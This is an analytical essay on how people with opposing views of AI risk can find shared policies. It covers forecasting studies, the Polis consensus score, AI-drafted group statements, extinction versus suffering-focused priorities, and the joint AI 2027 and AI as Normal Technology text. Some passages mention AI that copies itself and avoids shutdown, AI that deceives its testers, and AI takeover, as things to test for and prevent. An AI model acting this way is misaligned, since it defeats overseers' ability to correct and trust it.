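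The sceptical and worried participants agreed that AI would very likely outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic, 88% for the median worried participant). When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included disasters short of extinction, such as a halving of the population or widespread misery, the median probability was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the worried. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

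One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations before they would worry, and the worried participants would relax somewhat if years passed without one. Both sides therefore have a reason to support such tests, even though they expect different results.

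Yet Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Part of the reason is that a crux can bring two people closer on average only if they disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose Ana puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and Dev at 1%, and both give AI a 50% chance of showing the dangerous abilities. If it does, Ana will move to 30% and Dev to 2%. If it doesn't, she will move to 10% and he to 0%. The gap is now 19 points and will become either 28 or 10, which averages to 19. The average gap stays the same whenever two people agree on the odds of the event and the same person remains more worried whatever the outcome. If one of the outcomes would make them swap places, the average gap grows.

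For cooperation, the participants' remarks about policy may matter more than their forecasts. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity will die just as they would to a 25% chance. If many sceptics agree, they could support much of the worried group's programme. But the median sceptic's estimate was only 0.12%, and the two groups would still disagree about a policy so burdensome that only a 20% risk would justify it, so the measures they share are likely to be ones that impose little burden.

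The organisers chose participants they expected to be collaborative, and moderators stepped in when discussions turned combative. Most of the sceptics were generalists, so the study provides little evidence about sceptics who build AI for a living. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the worried participants.

Opponents in other fields don't usually change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such collaborations. About 34% reported that someone had changed their mind, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a complicated answer, for instance that they now knew when each side's theory held.

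Comparing forecasting records has not settled the disagreement so far. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament, held in 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then. Both groups had underestimated AI. For example, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. But people who did well on the short-term questions were no more likely to hold one view of the long-term danger than another, so the results give neither side a reason to defer to the other.

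The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a large panel that it surveys repeatedly, without making the members argue with each other. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the survey of May and June 2026, in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters were the sceptics in 2023, but here they were slightly more pessimistic than the experts. This suggests that measures against disasters of this size would have supporters in both groups. It isn't evidence that superforecasters have changed their minds about extinction, since the question concerns a far smaller disaster. Optimists and pessimists on the panel also agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk of a global catastrophe, because it leaves society less time to adapt.

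### Voting on short statements

In a survey, people can only react to statements the researcher thought of. Polis, an open-source tool that a small team in Seattle began building in 2012, lets participants write the statements themselves.

An organiser poses a question and usually adds a few starting statements. Each participant votes "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements by other people, and may add new ones. Participants can't reply to each other, so there is little opportunity to quarrel. The software compares voting records, places people who vote alike close together, and divides them into groups. Nobody has to say which camp they belong to, which is useful in a field where, as Bristow and colleagues complain, people get sorted into two camps that don't fit them.

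The best-known case comes from Taiwan, where taxi drivers were furious about Uber, which let people without a taxi licence drive passengers for money. In 2015 vTaiwan, a project in which volunteers and the government consult the public on new laws, opened a Polis conversation about it. The participants soon split into supporters and opponents of Uber. But they could see which statements appealed to both groups, and started writing more of those. By the end, large majorities on both sides agreed, for instance, that private cars carrying paying passengers should be registered and that drivers should be free to work with several companies. Officials then discussed the results with Uber and the taxi associations, and the government used them in drafting new rules.

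The voters had found rules that most of them could accept, but Uber had not promised to accept them, and the dispute continued. In 2017, Uber suspended its service in Taiwan for about two months after the government imposed heavy fines. It returned by working with licensed car rental companies.

To rank statements, Polis uses a score called *group-informed consensus*. Let A be the number of people in a group who agree with a statement and V the number who voted on it. The score is the product, over all the groups, of

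(A + 1) / (V + 2).

Each factor estimates how likely a member of that group is to agree. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate closer to 1/2 when few people have voted. The estimate is 1/2 for a group with no votes, and 2/3 instead of 1 for a group with a single vote in favour.

Suppose there are two groups, of 100 and 20 people. In the large group 80 agree with statement A, and in the small one 10 do. For statement B the numbers are 60 and 14. The scores are

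A: (81/102) × (11/22) ≈ 0.40
B: (61/102) × (15/22) ≈ 0.41.

B comes out slightly ahead, although only 74 people agree with it and 90 agree with A. In a plain count of votes, the large group would decide nearly everything. Because the score multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, a group of 20 counts as much as a group of 100, and extra votes from one group can't rescue a statement that the other strongly rejects. Bristow and colleagues give a reason to value support from both groups. They describe "surprising validators", people who back an idea that others expect their side to oppose, and who help the two sides understand each other.

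A high score doesn't show that a statement is in the overlap. B has the top score even though 46 of the 120 people don't agree with it. With three groups, a statement supported by 90%, 90% and 50% of their members scores about the same as one supported by 74% of each group, so the score doesn't show whether one group is badly split. Scores from different conversations aren't comparable either, because each extra group multiplies the score by another factor below 1. At 80% support in every group, a statement scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.41 with four.

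Voters can also game it. If 20 people who oppose outside audits of AI companies coordinate their votes, the software may treat them as a separate group, and by all voting against audits they can cut the score to less than a twentieth of what it would have been. This nearly gives them a veto. The definition of an overlap lets any member who really rejects an option veto it, but Polis can't distinguish such people from those who are only bargaining.

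In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The software sorted participants into two groups by opinion, and the groups agreed on most of the statements. This is an encouraging sign that people can agree on how chatbots should behave. It is weaker evidence about people who worry about AI risk, because they mostly disagree about larger matters, such as whether anyone should build superintelligence at all.

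### Group statements drafted by AI

Polis can only find agreement on statements that somebody has written down. If supporters of 10 weeks of safety testing and supporters of 20 post only their preferred numbers, nobody gets to vote on 15. A human mediator would suggest it, but good mediators are scarce and each can only work with a few people at a time.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to find what people share. They called it the "Habermas Machine" after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how people can reach an understanding by giving each other reasons.

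Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political or social question. The system uses these opinions to write several candidate group statements. A second model, which Tessler and colleagues trained on people's earlier ratings, predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and the system picks the winner of this simulated vote. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it. Tessler and colleagues improved the models over several rounds of data collection, aiming to maximise the group's approval.

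In the experiments, which had 5,734 participants, people showed a modest preference for the AI's statements, choosing them over those of human mediators about 56% of the time. They also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. A system that does about as well as a human mediator would still be useful, because it can work with thousands of groups at once.

Groups were also less divided after the exercise, an effect Tessler and colleagues did not find when people only read each other's opinions, without the AI's statements. They also report that the system gave dissenting views a prominent place in the statements, which helps answer the worry that a mediator will side with the majority.

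That last result is good for fairness, but it makes the statements harder to use as evidence of an overlap. Imagine that Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev discuss outside audits and the system writes, "Most of us support outside audits, though some fear they would delay useful products." Dev can approve this statement and still refuse audits, because he is only agreeing that it describes the group's opinions fairly. A group that wants to act together would have to ask its members whether they accept what the statement proposes, as well as whether they like the statement.

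Many participants changed their opinions and became less divided, so the method creates some agreement as well as discovering it. That may be fine if they changed their minds for good reasons. But earlier experiments found that chatbots can shift people's moral judgments in either direction, and the wording of a group statement could easily put slight pressure on participants. This would be especially awkward in a dispute about AI, because the people who most distrust AI companies would have to let one company's model summarise their objections.

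Later writers have mostly accepted the results but questioned how useful they are. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* starts from the old problem that democracies struggle to combine many participants, an equal say for each of them and careful discussion. It argues that AI could help by mediating fairly among large numbers of people and giving them reliable information, but concludes that this still depends on progress in both theory and experiments. Tessler and colleagues, who ran the original experiments, also warn that the results will be fair only if the users are representative of the population, which nobody can guarantee of volunteers.

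*Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the study in Communications of the ACM, calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships in a democracy. This objection has some force for a coalition. Rawls thought that people learn to trust each other by watching each other keep to fair terms over time. Two people who have typed their views into a machine and approved the same paragraph have not learned whether they can trust each other. That hardly matters for a vote on a local issue, but it matters a lot if Ana and Dev want to rely on each other when a bill comes up.

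### Bland statements and missing options

People who distrust these methods often complain that the winning statements are empty. This could happen with Polis. Suppose that, in the earlier example of groups of 100 and 20, 95 and 19 people respectively agree that AI developers should act responsibly, while 70 and 15 agree that large developers should pay for outside audits. The first statement scores about 0.86 and the second about 0.51. An organiser who reports only the top of the list will report the agreement on responsibility and omit the majority support for audits in both groups. Training a language model to maximise approval can also favour vague statements, and the most popular statement in Field's survey was only that researchers should be "concerned".

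The same mixture appears when researchers look for common ground by reading the literature. Bristow and colleagues list what AI ethics and AI safety researchers share. Both groups "aspire to ethical and responsible development of AI", an aim hardly anyone would reject. But both also think that technology companies usually fail to take ethics seriously, a claim that a company executive could easily reject. Both want assessments of a system's impact, a demand that a regulator could act on. Both also fear that mistakes people build into the technology now will be hard to undo later.

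The useful statements are still on the list, ranked below the bland ones. An organiser can set aside any statement that doesn't say who would have to do something differently and rank the rest, which puts the audits first. It also helps to mention a drawback, for example by asking whether people would still support audits that delayed a product by a month. There is some evidence that the AI-drafted statements aren't bland, since participants found them more informative than the ones humans wrote. But the human-written ones were also attempts at a group statement, and may have been bland too.

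A more radical answer is to report the disagreement openly. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that AI researchers have ways to produce and collect evidence but no established process for forming a scientific consensus on policy. He proposes borrowing one from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Its authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement through argument rather than voting. Where they can't, they rate the uncertainty on a fixed scale, and they can describe rival interpretations or attach dissenters' comments, so readers can see how far the agreement goes.

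Climate scientists could do this because they shared standards of evidence, which Rosenberg's two groups did not. The IPCC process also doesn't fully prevent blandness, because governments approve the summary of each report line by line, and any one of them can press for softer wording. AI companies fund much of the NeurIPS conference, which Bommasani proposes as host, and send many of its attendees. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules could deal with this.

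Whoever writes the options also has a lot of power over the result. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people in one survey to choose between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, with no way to say that all three scenarios were implausible. Field's nine statements are about what AI will do and how much to worry, so the answers couldn't reveal that two camps want the same law. Polis lets participants fill such gaps with their own statements, but an organiser chooses the question and can reject statements, and people who never heard about the conversation can't add any.

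The obvious remedy is to have opponents write the options together. Participants in the adversarial collaboration wrote their cruxes this way, and writers from both sides did the same at the workshop behind the joint text on *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. Opponents are good at noticing wording that commits nobody to anything or presupposes the other side's view. But writing together takes a lot of time and only works in small groups. It may also leave out someone like Ben, who fears a future full of suffering more than extinction, because neither side thought to invite him.

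## What people who fear extinction share with people who fear vast suffering

Ana and Ben are both longtermists, but Ana gives priority to preventing extinction or the collapse of civilisation, while Ben gives priority to preventing s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. People who think like Ben point out that a civilisation that survives could contain such suffering. It might use AI systems that can suffer, run simulations so detailed that the creatures in them feel pain, or take wild animals to other planets, where they would still suffer from hunger and parasites.

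Such a future need not be miserable on the whole. Suppose it holds a trillion people, of whom 99% are very happy and 1% suffer terribly. The 1% comes to ten billion people, more than are alive today. Count each happy person as +1 and each suffering person as −w, where w is the weight someone puts on suffering. Every hundred people then contribute

99 − w

to the value of the future. Ana sets w at 1, gets 98, and thinks this future is wonderful. Someone who sets w at 50 still prefers it to an empty universe. Ben sets w at 1,000 and gets −901. Others hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, so no finite w describes their view.

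People's priorities depend on their beliefs as well as their values. If Ana came to expect that 60% of future people would suffer, she would calculate 40 − 60 = −20 and might adopt Ben's priorities without changing w.

*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, by a small team that had set out to criticise the usual case for preventing extinction, defends a view close to Ben's. Many people would not accept a week of the worst possible torture in exchange for any amount of happiness. The essay says they should trust that refusal unless somebody has a good argument that enough happiness can outweigh any harm. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky had argued that since people sensibly accept a tiny risk of dying young for a modest benefit, a large enough benefit should justify any harm. The essay replies that death takes away something good while torture adds something bad, so people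 can treat the two differently.

But people drive to parties knowing that a crash could leave them in agony, so they seem to accept small risks of terrible suffering. Ben could answer that a car crash is nowhere near the worst torture possible. Looking for overlapping values is most useful when neither side is likely to persuade the other soon, as is the case here.

### What both want from a civilisation that survives

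In *Common ground for longtermists*, Baumann (2020) sets extinction aside and asks what both groups would want if civilisation survives. He names four goals that he thinks almost all longtermists can share. The Center for Reducing Suffering published the essay, so the list comes from the side that fears vast suffering.

The first goal is to improve people's values. Baumann wants more people to be impartially altruistic and to care about all sentient beings, including animals, future individuals and perhaps digital minds. Ana has reason to want this because the values of whoever is in charge will largely determine what humanity does with its future. Ben has reason to want it because indifference causes much suffering, as on factory farms, and people who already care about animals may be less likely to mistreat digital minds. But Ana might also want people to believe that creating happy lives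 is good, which Ben would see as encouraging people to create more lives of every kind. So they can campaign together for concern about sentient beings, but not for a complete morality.

Both also want compromise instead of conflict. Ana fears a war between great powers because it could destroy civilisation. Ben worries about what people or AI systems might do in a conflict, such as deliberately creating suffering to force the other side to give in. Advanced technology could make some compromises easy. Baumann's example is cultured meat, which would spare animals without anyone having to change their diet.

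Under "foresight and prudence", he asks for careful moral reflection and for precautions before anyone develops a powerful technology. Ana accepts this because a single mistake with AI could be fatal, and Ben because competition could produce a world of suffering that nobody chose. Rushing to settle space may raise both kinds of risk, so a temporary rule like MacAskill's ban on settling other stars before 2100 should suit them both. They would probably disagree once the ban ended, because Ana would want to settle other stars and Ben would not.

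The last goal is a better political system, above all one that prevents permanent totalitarian rule. Past dictatorships ended or covered only part of the world, but a future one might be global and permanent. Ana would consider a permanent dictatorship an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, because humanity would lose most of its prospects. Ben fears that a cruel or fanatical ruler could cause vast suffering that nobody could stop. Both therefore have a reason to keep malevolent people out of power.

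Baumann leaves open how much anyone can do about values or political systems. His four items are also goals rather than proposals, and Ana and Ben could endorse "better values" as easily as others endorse "responsible AI". But the reasons for these goals are more specific, and some lead directly to policies. For instance, requiring several people to approve any military use of an AI system would address both Ana's fear of a coup and Ben's fear of a sadistic leader.

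A shared goal gives people a reason to work together, but it may not be the best use of anyone's time. If Ana is good at preventing pandemics and Ben at designing AI systems that fail safely, each might achieve more by specialising than by joining a shared campaign against dictatorship.

### Does the overlap include preventing extinction?

Baumann discusses extinction in two footnotes. In the first, he says that work to prevent nuclear war or pandemics may have effects that Ben would welcome, such as more stable world politics. He adds that even someone who cares only about suffering could want humanity to survive if aliens with worse values would otherwise settle the same part of space. In the second, he says that many value systems favour preventing extinction, so he doesn't regard such work as uncooperative. Someone who gives priority to reducing suffering can also value humanity's survival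 for other reasons. Ben might think, for example, that the deaths of everyone now alive would be a terrible wrong.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) go further in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, where they expect our descendants to have values we would mostly endorse after reflection, and the technology to act on them. They also give people like Ben some reasons to agree that survival is good, including the one about aliens.

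That argument depends on two numbers. Let p be the probability that another civilisation settles our part of space if humans die out, and let x be how many times as much suffering it would cause as humans would. If human survival leads to 1 unit of suffering, extinction leads to p × x units on average. Someone who only wants to reduce suffering should prefer human survival if

p × x > 1.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that p is about 30%, so x would have to be above 3.3. Nobody has good evidence that aliens would be three times as bad as humans. They would also probably arrive millions or billions of years later, when less of the universe would be within reach, which makes x smaller.

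Brauner and Grosse-Holz also suggest that our descendants could relieve suffering that may already exist elsewhere in the universe. In a rough calculation, they assume that future people will spend 40 times as much on aims we would endorse as on the opposite aims, and conclude that survival reduces suffering overall. With a ratio of 10 to 1, the same calculation implies that survival increases suffering overall. Ben would also say that some aims many people endorse, such as spreading life, could increase suffering.

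The case is better for disasters that leave survivors, as most nuclear wars and pandemics probably would. Suppose the survivors' descendants have a 90% chance of rebuilding a civilisation that settles space. The same inequality applies, but x now compares the rebuilt civilisation with ours and only has to exceed 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. So Ben should want to prevent the disaster if he thinks the rebuilt civilisation would cause more than about 11% more suffering than ours. This is plausible, because people who grew up in the ruins might be crueller and less trusting. But they might also be more careful, having seen what went wrong.

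By the same reasoning, Ben has little to gain from a project that only helps survivors rebuild, such as a store of seeds and machinery, though Ana would gladly fund it. The project would make space settlement more likely, perhaps by a harsher civilisation.

One contributor to *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* argued that extinction might be better, then rejected that view. The reason was that nearly all the expected value lies in extreme outcomes, in which a powerful AI deliberately makes the world as good or as bad as it can. People are much more likely to build an AI that aims at good than one that aims at harm, so survival is good on average. The contributor had agreed to criticise extinction risk reduction before doing much research, which makes a conclusion in its favour somewhat more credible. But the argument will hardly persuade Ben if he thinks extreme suffering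 is a thousand times as important as happiness, because a small chance of the worst outcome can then cancel out a large chance of the best one.

Others argue that because we don't know whether Ana or Ben is right, we could keep our options open by making sure that humanity survives and letting wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. But descendants wise enough to make this decision well would probably avoid most s-risks anyway, and Ben fears the futures in which such people never get control. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also think that keeping options open is a weak argument.

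Even people with Ana's values may disagree about extinction if they treat risk differently. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and the future has a 70% chance of being worth 100 and a 30% chance of being worth −100. The future's expected value is 40, so it is much better than extinction. But a cautious person might give bad outcomes extra weight, for example by squaring the probability of the good one. The weights are then 0.49 and 0.51, and the future is worth 49 − 51 = −2, which is worse than extinction. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that longtermists should use a cautious rule of this kind, and that such rules sometimes favour extinction. As the paper notes, many readers will conclude that something in the argument has gone wrong. The example still shows that people can disagree about extinction because of their attitudes to risk, as well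 as their ends and beliefs.

None of this gives Ben a good reason to try to cause extinction. Most people, including many who give priority to suffering, would consider that monstrous. The attempt would discredit everyone who works to reduce suffering, and if it failed, it could leave behind the brutal world he fears. People who work on s-risks generally insist that no one should try it. The two groups therefore share a firm rule against raising the risk of extinction, though they don't clearly agree on every effort to lower it.

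### AI alignment

Research on AI alignment tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Ana, who fears extinction, supports it because a powerful system with other goals might kill everyone. Ben, who fears vast suffering, supports it because an AI that destroyed humanity would probably not leave the universe empty. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, so the AI might settle space itself.

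Alignment is probably good on most suffering-focused views, because an AI with no concern for suffering would cause it whenever that was even slightly useful. It might create huge numbers of subordinate programs that learn through something like pain, or simulate the history of life to study it. It might also fight or threaten other AI systems. An AI that shared humane values could still run simulations, but it would give up some efficiency to make them less cruel.

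The doubt comes from alignment that nearly succeeds. An arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, doesn't involve minds. But a system that tries to create as many happy minds as possible, with a slightly wrong idea of happiness, could fill space with minds that suffer. Another system might care about people but ignore simpler digital creatures, or obey a ruler who hates some other group. Even a well-aligned system could attract threats to create suffering, because such threats only work on someone who cares about preventing it.

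A small calculation shows how much depends on such near misses. Suppose an unaligned AI would cause 10 units of suffering, a fully aligned one 1 unit, and a near miss 100. Alignment research turns some futures with an unaligned AI into one of the other kinds. If a share q of these become near misses, the average suffering in them changes from 10 to

(1 − q) × 1 + q × 100 = 1 + 99q.

This is an improvement if q is below 1/11, or about 9%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A q of 10% would trouble Ana much less, because the other 90% of these futures would be as good as she could hope for.

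So Ana and Ben are more likely to agree on certain kinds of alignment research than on the field as a whole. Both have reason to support *corrigible* AI, which people can correct or switch off, because that gives people time to notice mistakes. Both can support building limited systems first, without trying to write all of human values into an early design. They should also agree on preventing a race between AI developers, since a rushed project is more likely to fail in one of the ways they fear.

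They may still disagree about which system to release. Suppose one design has a 90% chance of avoiding an AI takeover and would prevent 30% of the suffering of digital minds, while another has a 75% chance and would prevent 70%. Ana would choose the first design, and Ben might well choose the second. If each of them prefers either design to no agreement, both designs are in the overlap, so they can't use the overlap to choose between them.

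The table summarises both positions. Its entries are inferred from the arguments above, because nobody has surveyed the two groups on these items.

| Intervention | Focus on extinction | Focus on s-risks |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting concern for all sentient beings | accept | accept |
| Preventing war between great powers | accept | accept |
| Keeping malevolent people out of power | accept | accept |
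| Preventing a race to build advanced AI | accept | accept |
| Research on AI that fails safely | accept | accept |
| AI alignment research in general | accept | uncertain, probably accept |
| Preventing pandemics | accept | uncertain |
| Helping survivors rebuild civilisation | accept | reject, unless it has other benefits |
| Settling other stars after 2100 | accept | reject |
| Deliberately raising the risk of extinction | reject | reject |

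Whether Ana and Ben both accept an option depends almost entirely on Ben's column. He accepts fewer options than Ana, mostly because he doubts the value of anything that makes a large future more likely.

### Shared risk factors and a safe distance

People who work on s-risks have since tried to widen the overlap by looking at *risk factors* instead of particular disasters. Similarly, doctors can advise patients to stop smoking without knowing whether they would otherwise get cancer or heart disease. Political polarisation, arms races and cruel leaders could contribute to extinction, to s-risks and to suffering in the near future. Ana and Ben can work against these factors without agreeing on which disaster matters most. Chloe, who works on the harms AI does now, might join them.

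Ana also has some reason to care about s-risks for their own sake. Preventing extinction is like buying more tickets in a lottery where some tickets lead to horrible outcomes. Making these outcomes rarer improves every ticket, including those Ana already holds. Practically everyone can agree to make them rarer if all else is equal. But if the proposed way to prevent an s-risk is to give up on settling space, Ana would lose most of the prizes too.

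A related idea is that society should stay well away from conditions in which several dangers would combine, because nobody can list every way the future might go terribly wrong. A cruel dictator in a peaceful world of many states is bad, but one with superintelligent AI in the middle of a war could be incomparably worse. Supporters conclude that it is better to hold many risk factors at fairly safe levels than to eliminate one of them.

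The conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that the dangers multiply. Suppose four factors each triple the risk, making it 3⁴ = 81 times as high. Removing one factor entirely cuts its multiplier from 3 to 1 and the total to 27. Spreading the same reduction evenly cuts each multiplier to 2.5 and the total only to about 39. A broad approach is better if the first improvements on each factor are much cheaper than the last ones. If the money needed to remove one factor could instead cut all four multipliers from 3 to 2, the total would fall to 16. Such a difference in cost is plausible for something like political hatred, which people can reduce but hardly abolish.

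Risk factors give people with different fears a practical task in common, but they may do less to bring those people's top priorities together. The best way to prevent extinction is very unlikely to also be the best way to prevent s-risks, so both groups will probably want to spend part of their money separately.

### Is the cooperation one-sided?

Some people who follow this debate have the impression that the suffering-focused side argues for cooperation more than the extinction-focused side does, and there is evidence for this. Baumann's essay came from an organisation devoted to reducing suffering, and Brian Tomasik, who has written at length on the subject, has also argued for compromise between value systems. It is harder to find an essay in which someone focused on extinction considers how to accommodate people like Ben.

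One innocent explanation is that people with Ben's priorities are probably a minority among longtermists, and a minority gains more from a norm of cooperation. If nine in ten donors think like Ana, she can expect most of the money to go where she wants even without an agreement. Another is that people like Ben have a motive to stress how cooperative they are, because critics often ask whether they would painlessly kill everyone if they could.

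Some people who focus on extinction have also addressed concerns about suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in work funded by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a mainstream organisation in this community, consider what extinction would mean for people who give priority to suffering. They argue that such people should support preventing extinction, which is more persuasion than compromise. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that groups with different moral views will trade with each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn that AI could kill everyone, has argued for a technical recommendation that Ben badly wants: early AI designs should not try to capture human values in full, because a near miss could be so bad.

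So the complaint is roughly right about who writes the appeals, but these statements are evidence against the idea that people who fear extinction don't care about s-risks. What each group gives up would be a better measure of its concern than what it publishes. Ben's side promises not to obstruct work that some of its members think will do harm. Ana's side would make a comparable sacrifice if it chose the AI designs least likely to end in a near miss, even when this slowed the research. Ana might object that leaving other people's life-saving work alone is ordinary decency and doesn't entitle Ben to anything in return.

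## Joint statements on AI by people on opposite sides

Ana and Ben are imaginary, but between November 2025 and July 2026, real people on opposite sides of other disputes about AI published three joint texts. Two teams with very different expectations about AI wrote one. Conservatives, progressives, unions and churches signed another, and employees of competing AI companies signed the third.

### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

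The text by the two teams grew out of a two-day workshop hosted in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Thomas Larsen, from the *AI 2027* team, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, worked there with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who belonged to neither team. They looked for questions about the next few years on which the two sides held strong and opposite views, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then talked to the other authors and wrote a draft, which they all revised until they were satisfied. Asterisk published the result that November.

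People who meet in order to agree will usually find something to sign. These people were looking for disagreements, so their failure to find them is better evidence of real agreement. That agreement covers only the next few years, and they say they disagree "wildly" about the long term.

The long-term dispute is about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The *AI 2027* side expects this to start within two to ten years and to produce AI that overcomes nearly every obstacle, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the main obstacles are outside the AI systems, so an AI can't remove them by redesigning itself. In their view, companies would still have to test products and learn from real use, and institutions would still have to change.

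While the joint text was being prepared, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. Each view is a coherent account of how technology changes society, so someone who takes half of each may end up with contradictory beliefs. The two sides also disagree about what divides them. One regards recursive self-improvement as the crux, while the other barely mentioned it in its original essay.

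This is a good argument against splitting the difference between two sets of beliefs, but it doesn't apply to finding policies both sides support, since that doesn't require shared beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider common ground on policy more important than agreement on beliefs.

The joint text has 11 points. The authors describe the first five as mainly predictions and the rest as proposals for action, though some of those are also beliefs. They use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, including learning new tasks and working on its own.

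| Point | Kind | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | forecast | nobody |
| 2. Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal | conditional forecast | nobody |
| 3. AI will probably saturate most existing benchmarks soon | forecast | nobody |
| 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | forecast | nobody |
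| 5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | forecast | nobody |
| 6. AI alignment is unsolved | belief, with a call for research | funders and developers |
| 7. AIs must not control critical systems | policy | whoever runs those systems |
| 8. Transparency, auditing and reporting help | policy | AI developers |
| 9. Governments must be able to follow the industry | policy | governments |
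| 10. It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy | judgment, with a loose policy | governments and others |
| 11. A secret, rapid improvement of AI would be bad | judgment, with a policy | developers and governments |

Some of the forecasts have held up better than others. The authors thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might do at least as well as expert humans on every capability benchmark, or standard test, in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They thought the same might be true even of ARC-AGI-3, on which the best AI scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7% on its standard setup and 99.9% on a setup with features designed by OpenAI.

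The forecast looks sound and, if anything, cautious. But people who agree that something is possible may disagree about how likely it is. A perfect score also wouldn't settle the main dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor consider these tests poor measures of real work. They said in advance that an AI could saturate a programming benchmark without being able to replace programmers.

A claimed mathematical proof may challenge the authors' forecast that AIs in early 2029 would probably still be unable to "independently discover new science". In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his blog post *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He added that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. If this holds up, AI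 can contribute to first-rate research much earlier than the authors expected. It doesn't refute the forecast outright, because a human shares the credit. A proof also needs no laboratory work or real-world experience, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to get stuck.

There is a clearer problem with the first forecast, which was that as AI automated parts of AI research, other parts would hold the work up, so progress would speed up but "not dramatically". In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That is compatible with the forecast, since writing code is only one part of research. But *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a November report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's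 development, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. If that is right, either the forecast was wrong or strong AGI is close. The *AI 2027* authors had partly allowed for this in a footnote saying that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

Daniel Kokotajlo's expectations have also changed. His median date for strong AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and 2030 when he signed the joint text. By November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194*, Kokotajlo's baseline scenario had AI improving itself explosively in 2027. All the authors had agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo presumably no longer believes this. Mowshowitz thinks many people have changed their forecasts too much, and advises readers to also prepare for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

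At least one author stopped agreeing with the shared forecasts after about a year. Agreement on the policies should last longer, because the authors chose measures they think are sensible whichever side is right about the future.

The proposed policies include mandatory transparency about safety measures, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and independent audits of systems during training and again at the end. Developers would explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe, and outside researchers would have "safe harbours" to study safety without fear of legal trouble. Nobody would give today's AIs autonomous control over data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions.

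The two sides agree on how to approach alignment, but for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people can keep AI under control without solving alignment, and that this isn't particularly hard. *AI 2027* predicts that such controls will fail as AI becomes far more capable than people, and so treats alignment as essential. Both sides can still support alignment research, build other safeguards, and treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

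The text doesn't say what should happen after an audit, or how large a developer has to be before the rules apply. If auditors found, halfway through training, that a system deceives its testers, Kokotajlo might want the developer to stop, while Kapoor might be satisfied if the developer kept the system away from anything important. A legislator could use the text as an outline for a bill but would have to settle the hardest clauses alone.

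The authors said they were still working together on ways to measure which of the two futures is approaching. Narayanan and Kapoor also planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early-warning system. The AI Futures Project separately went further, with a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040.

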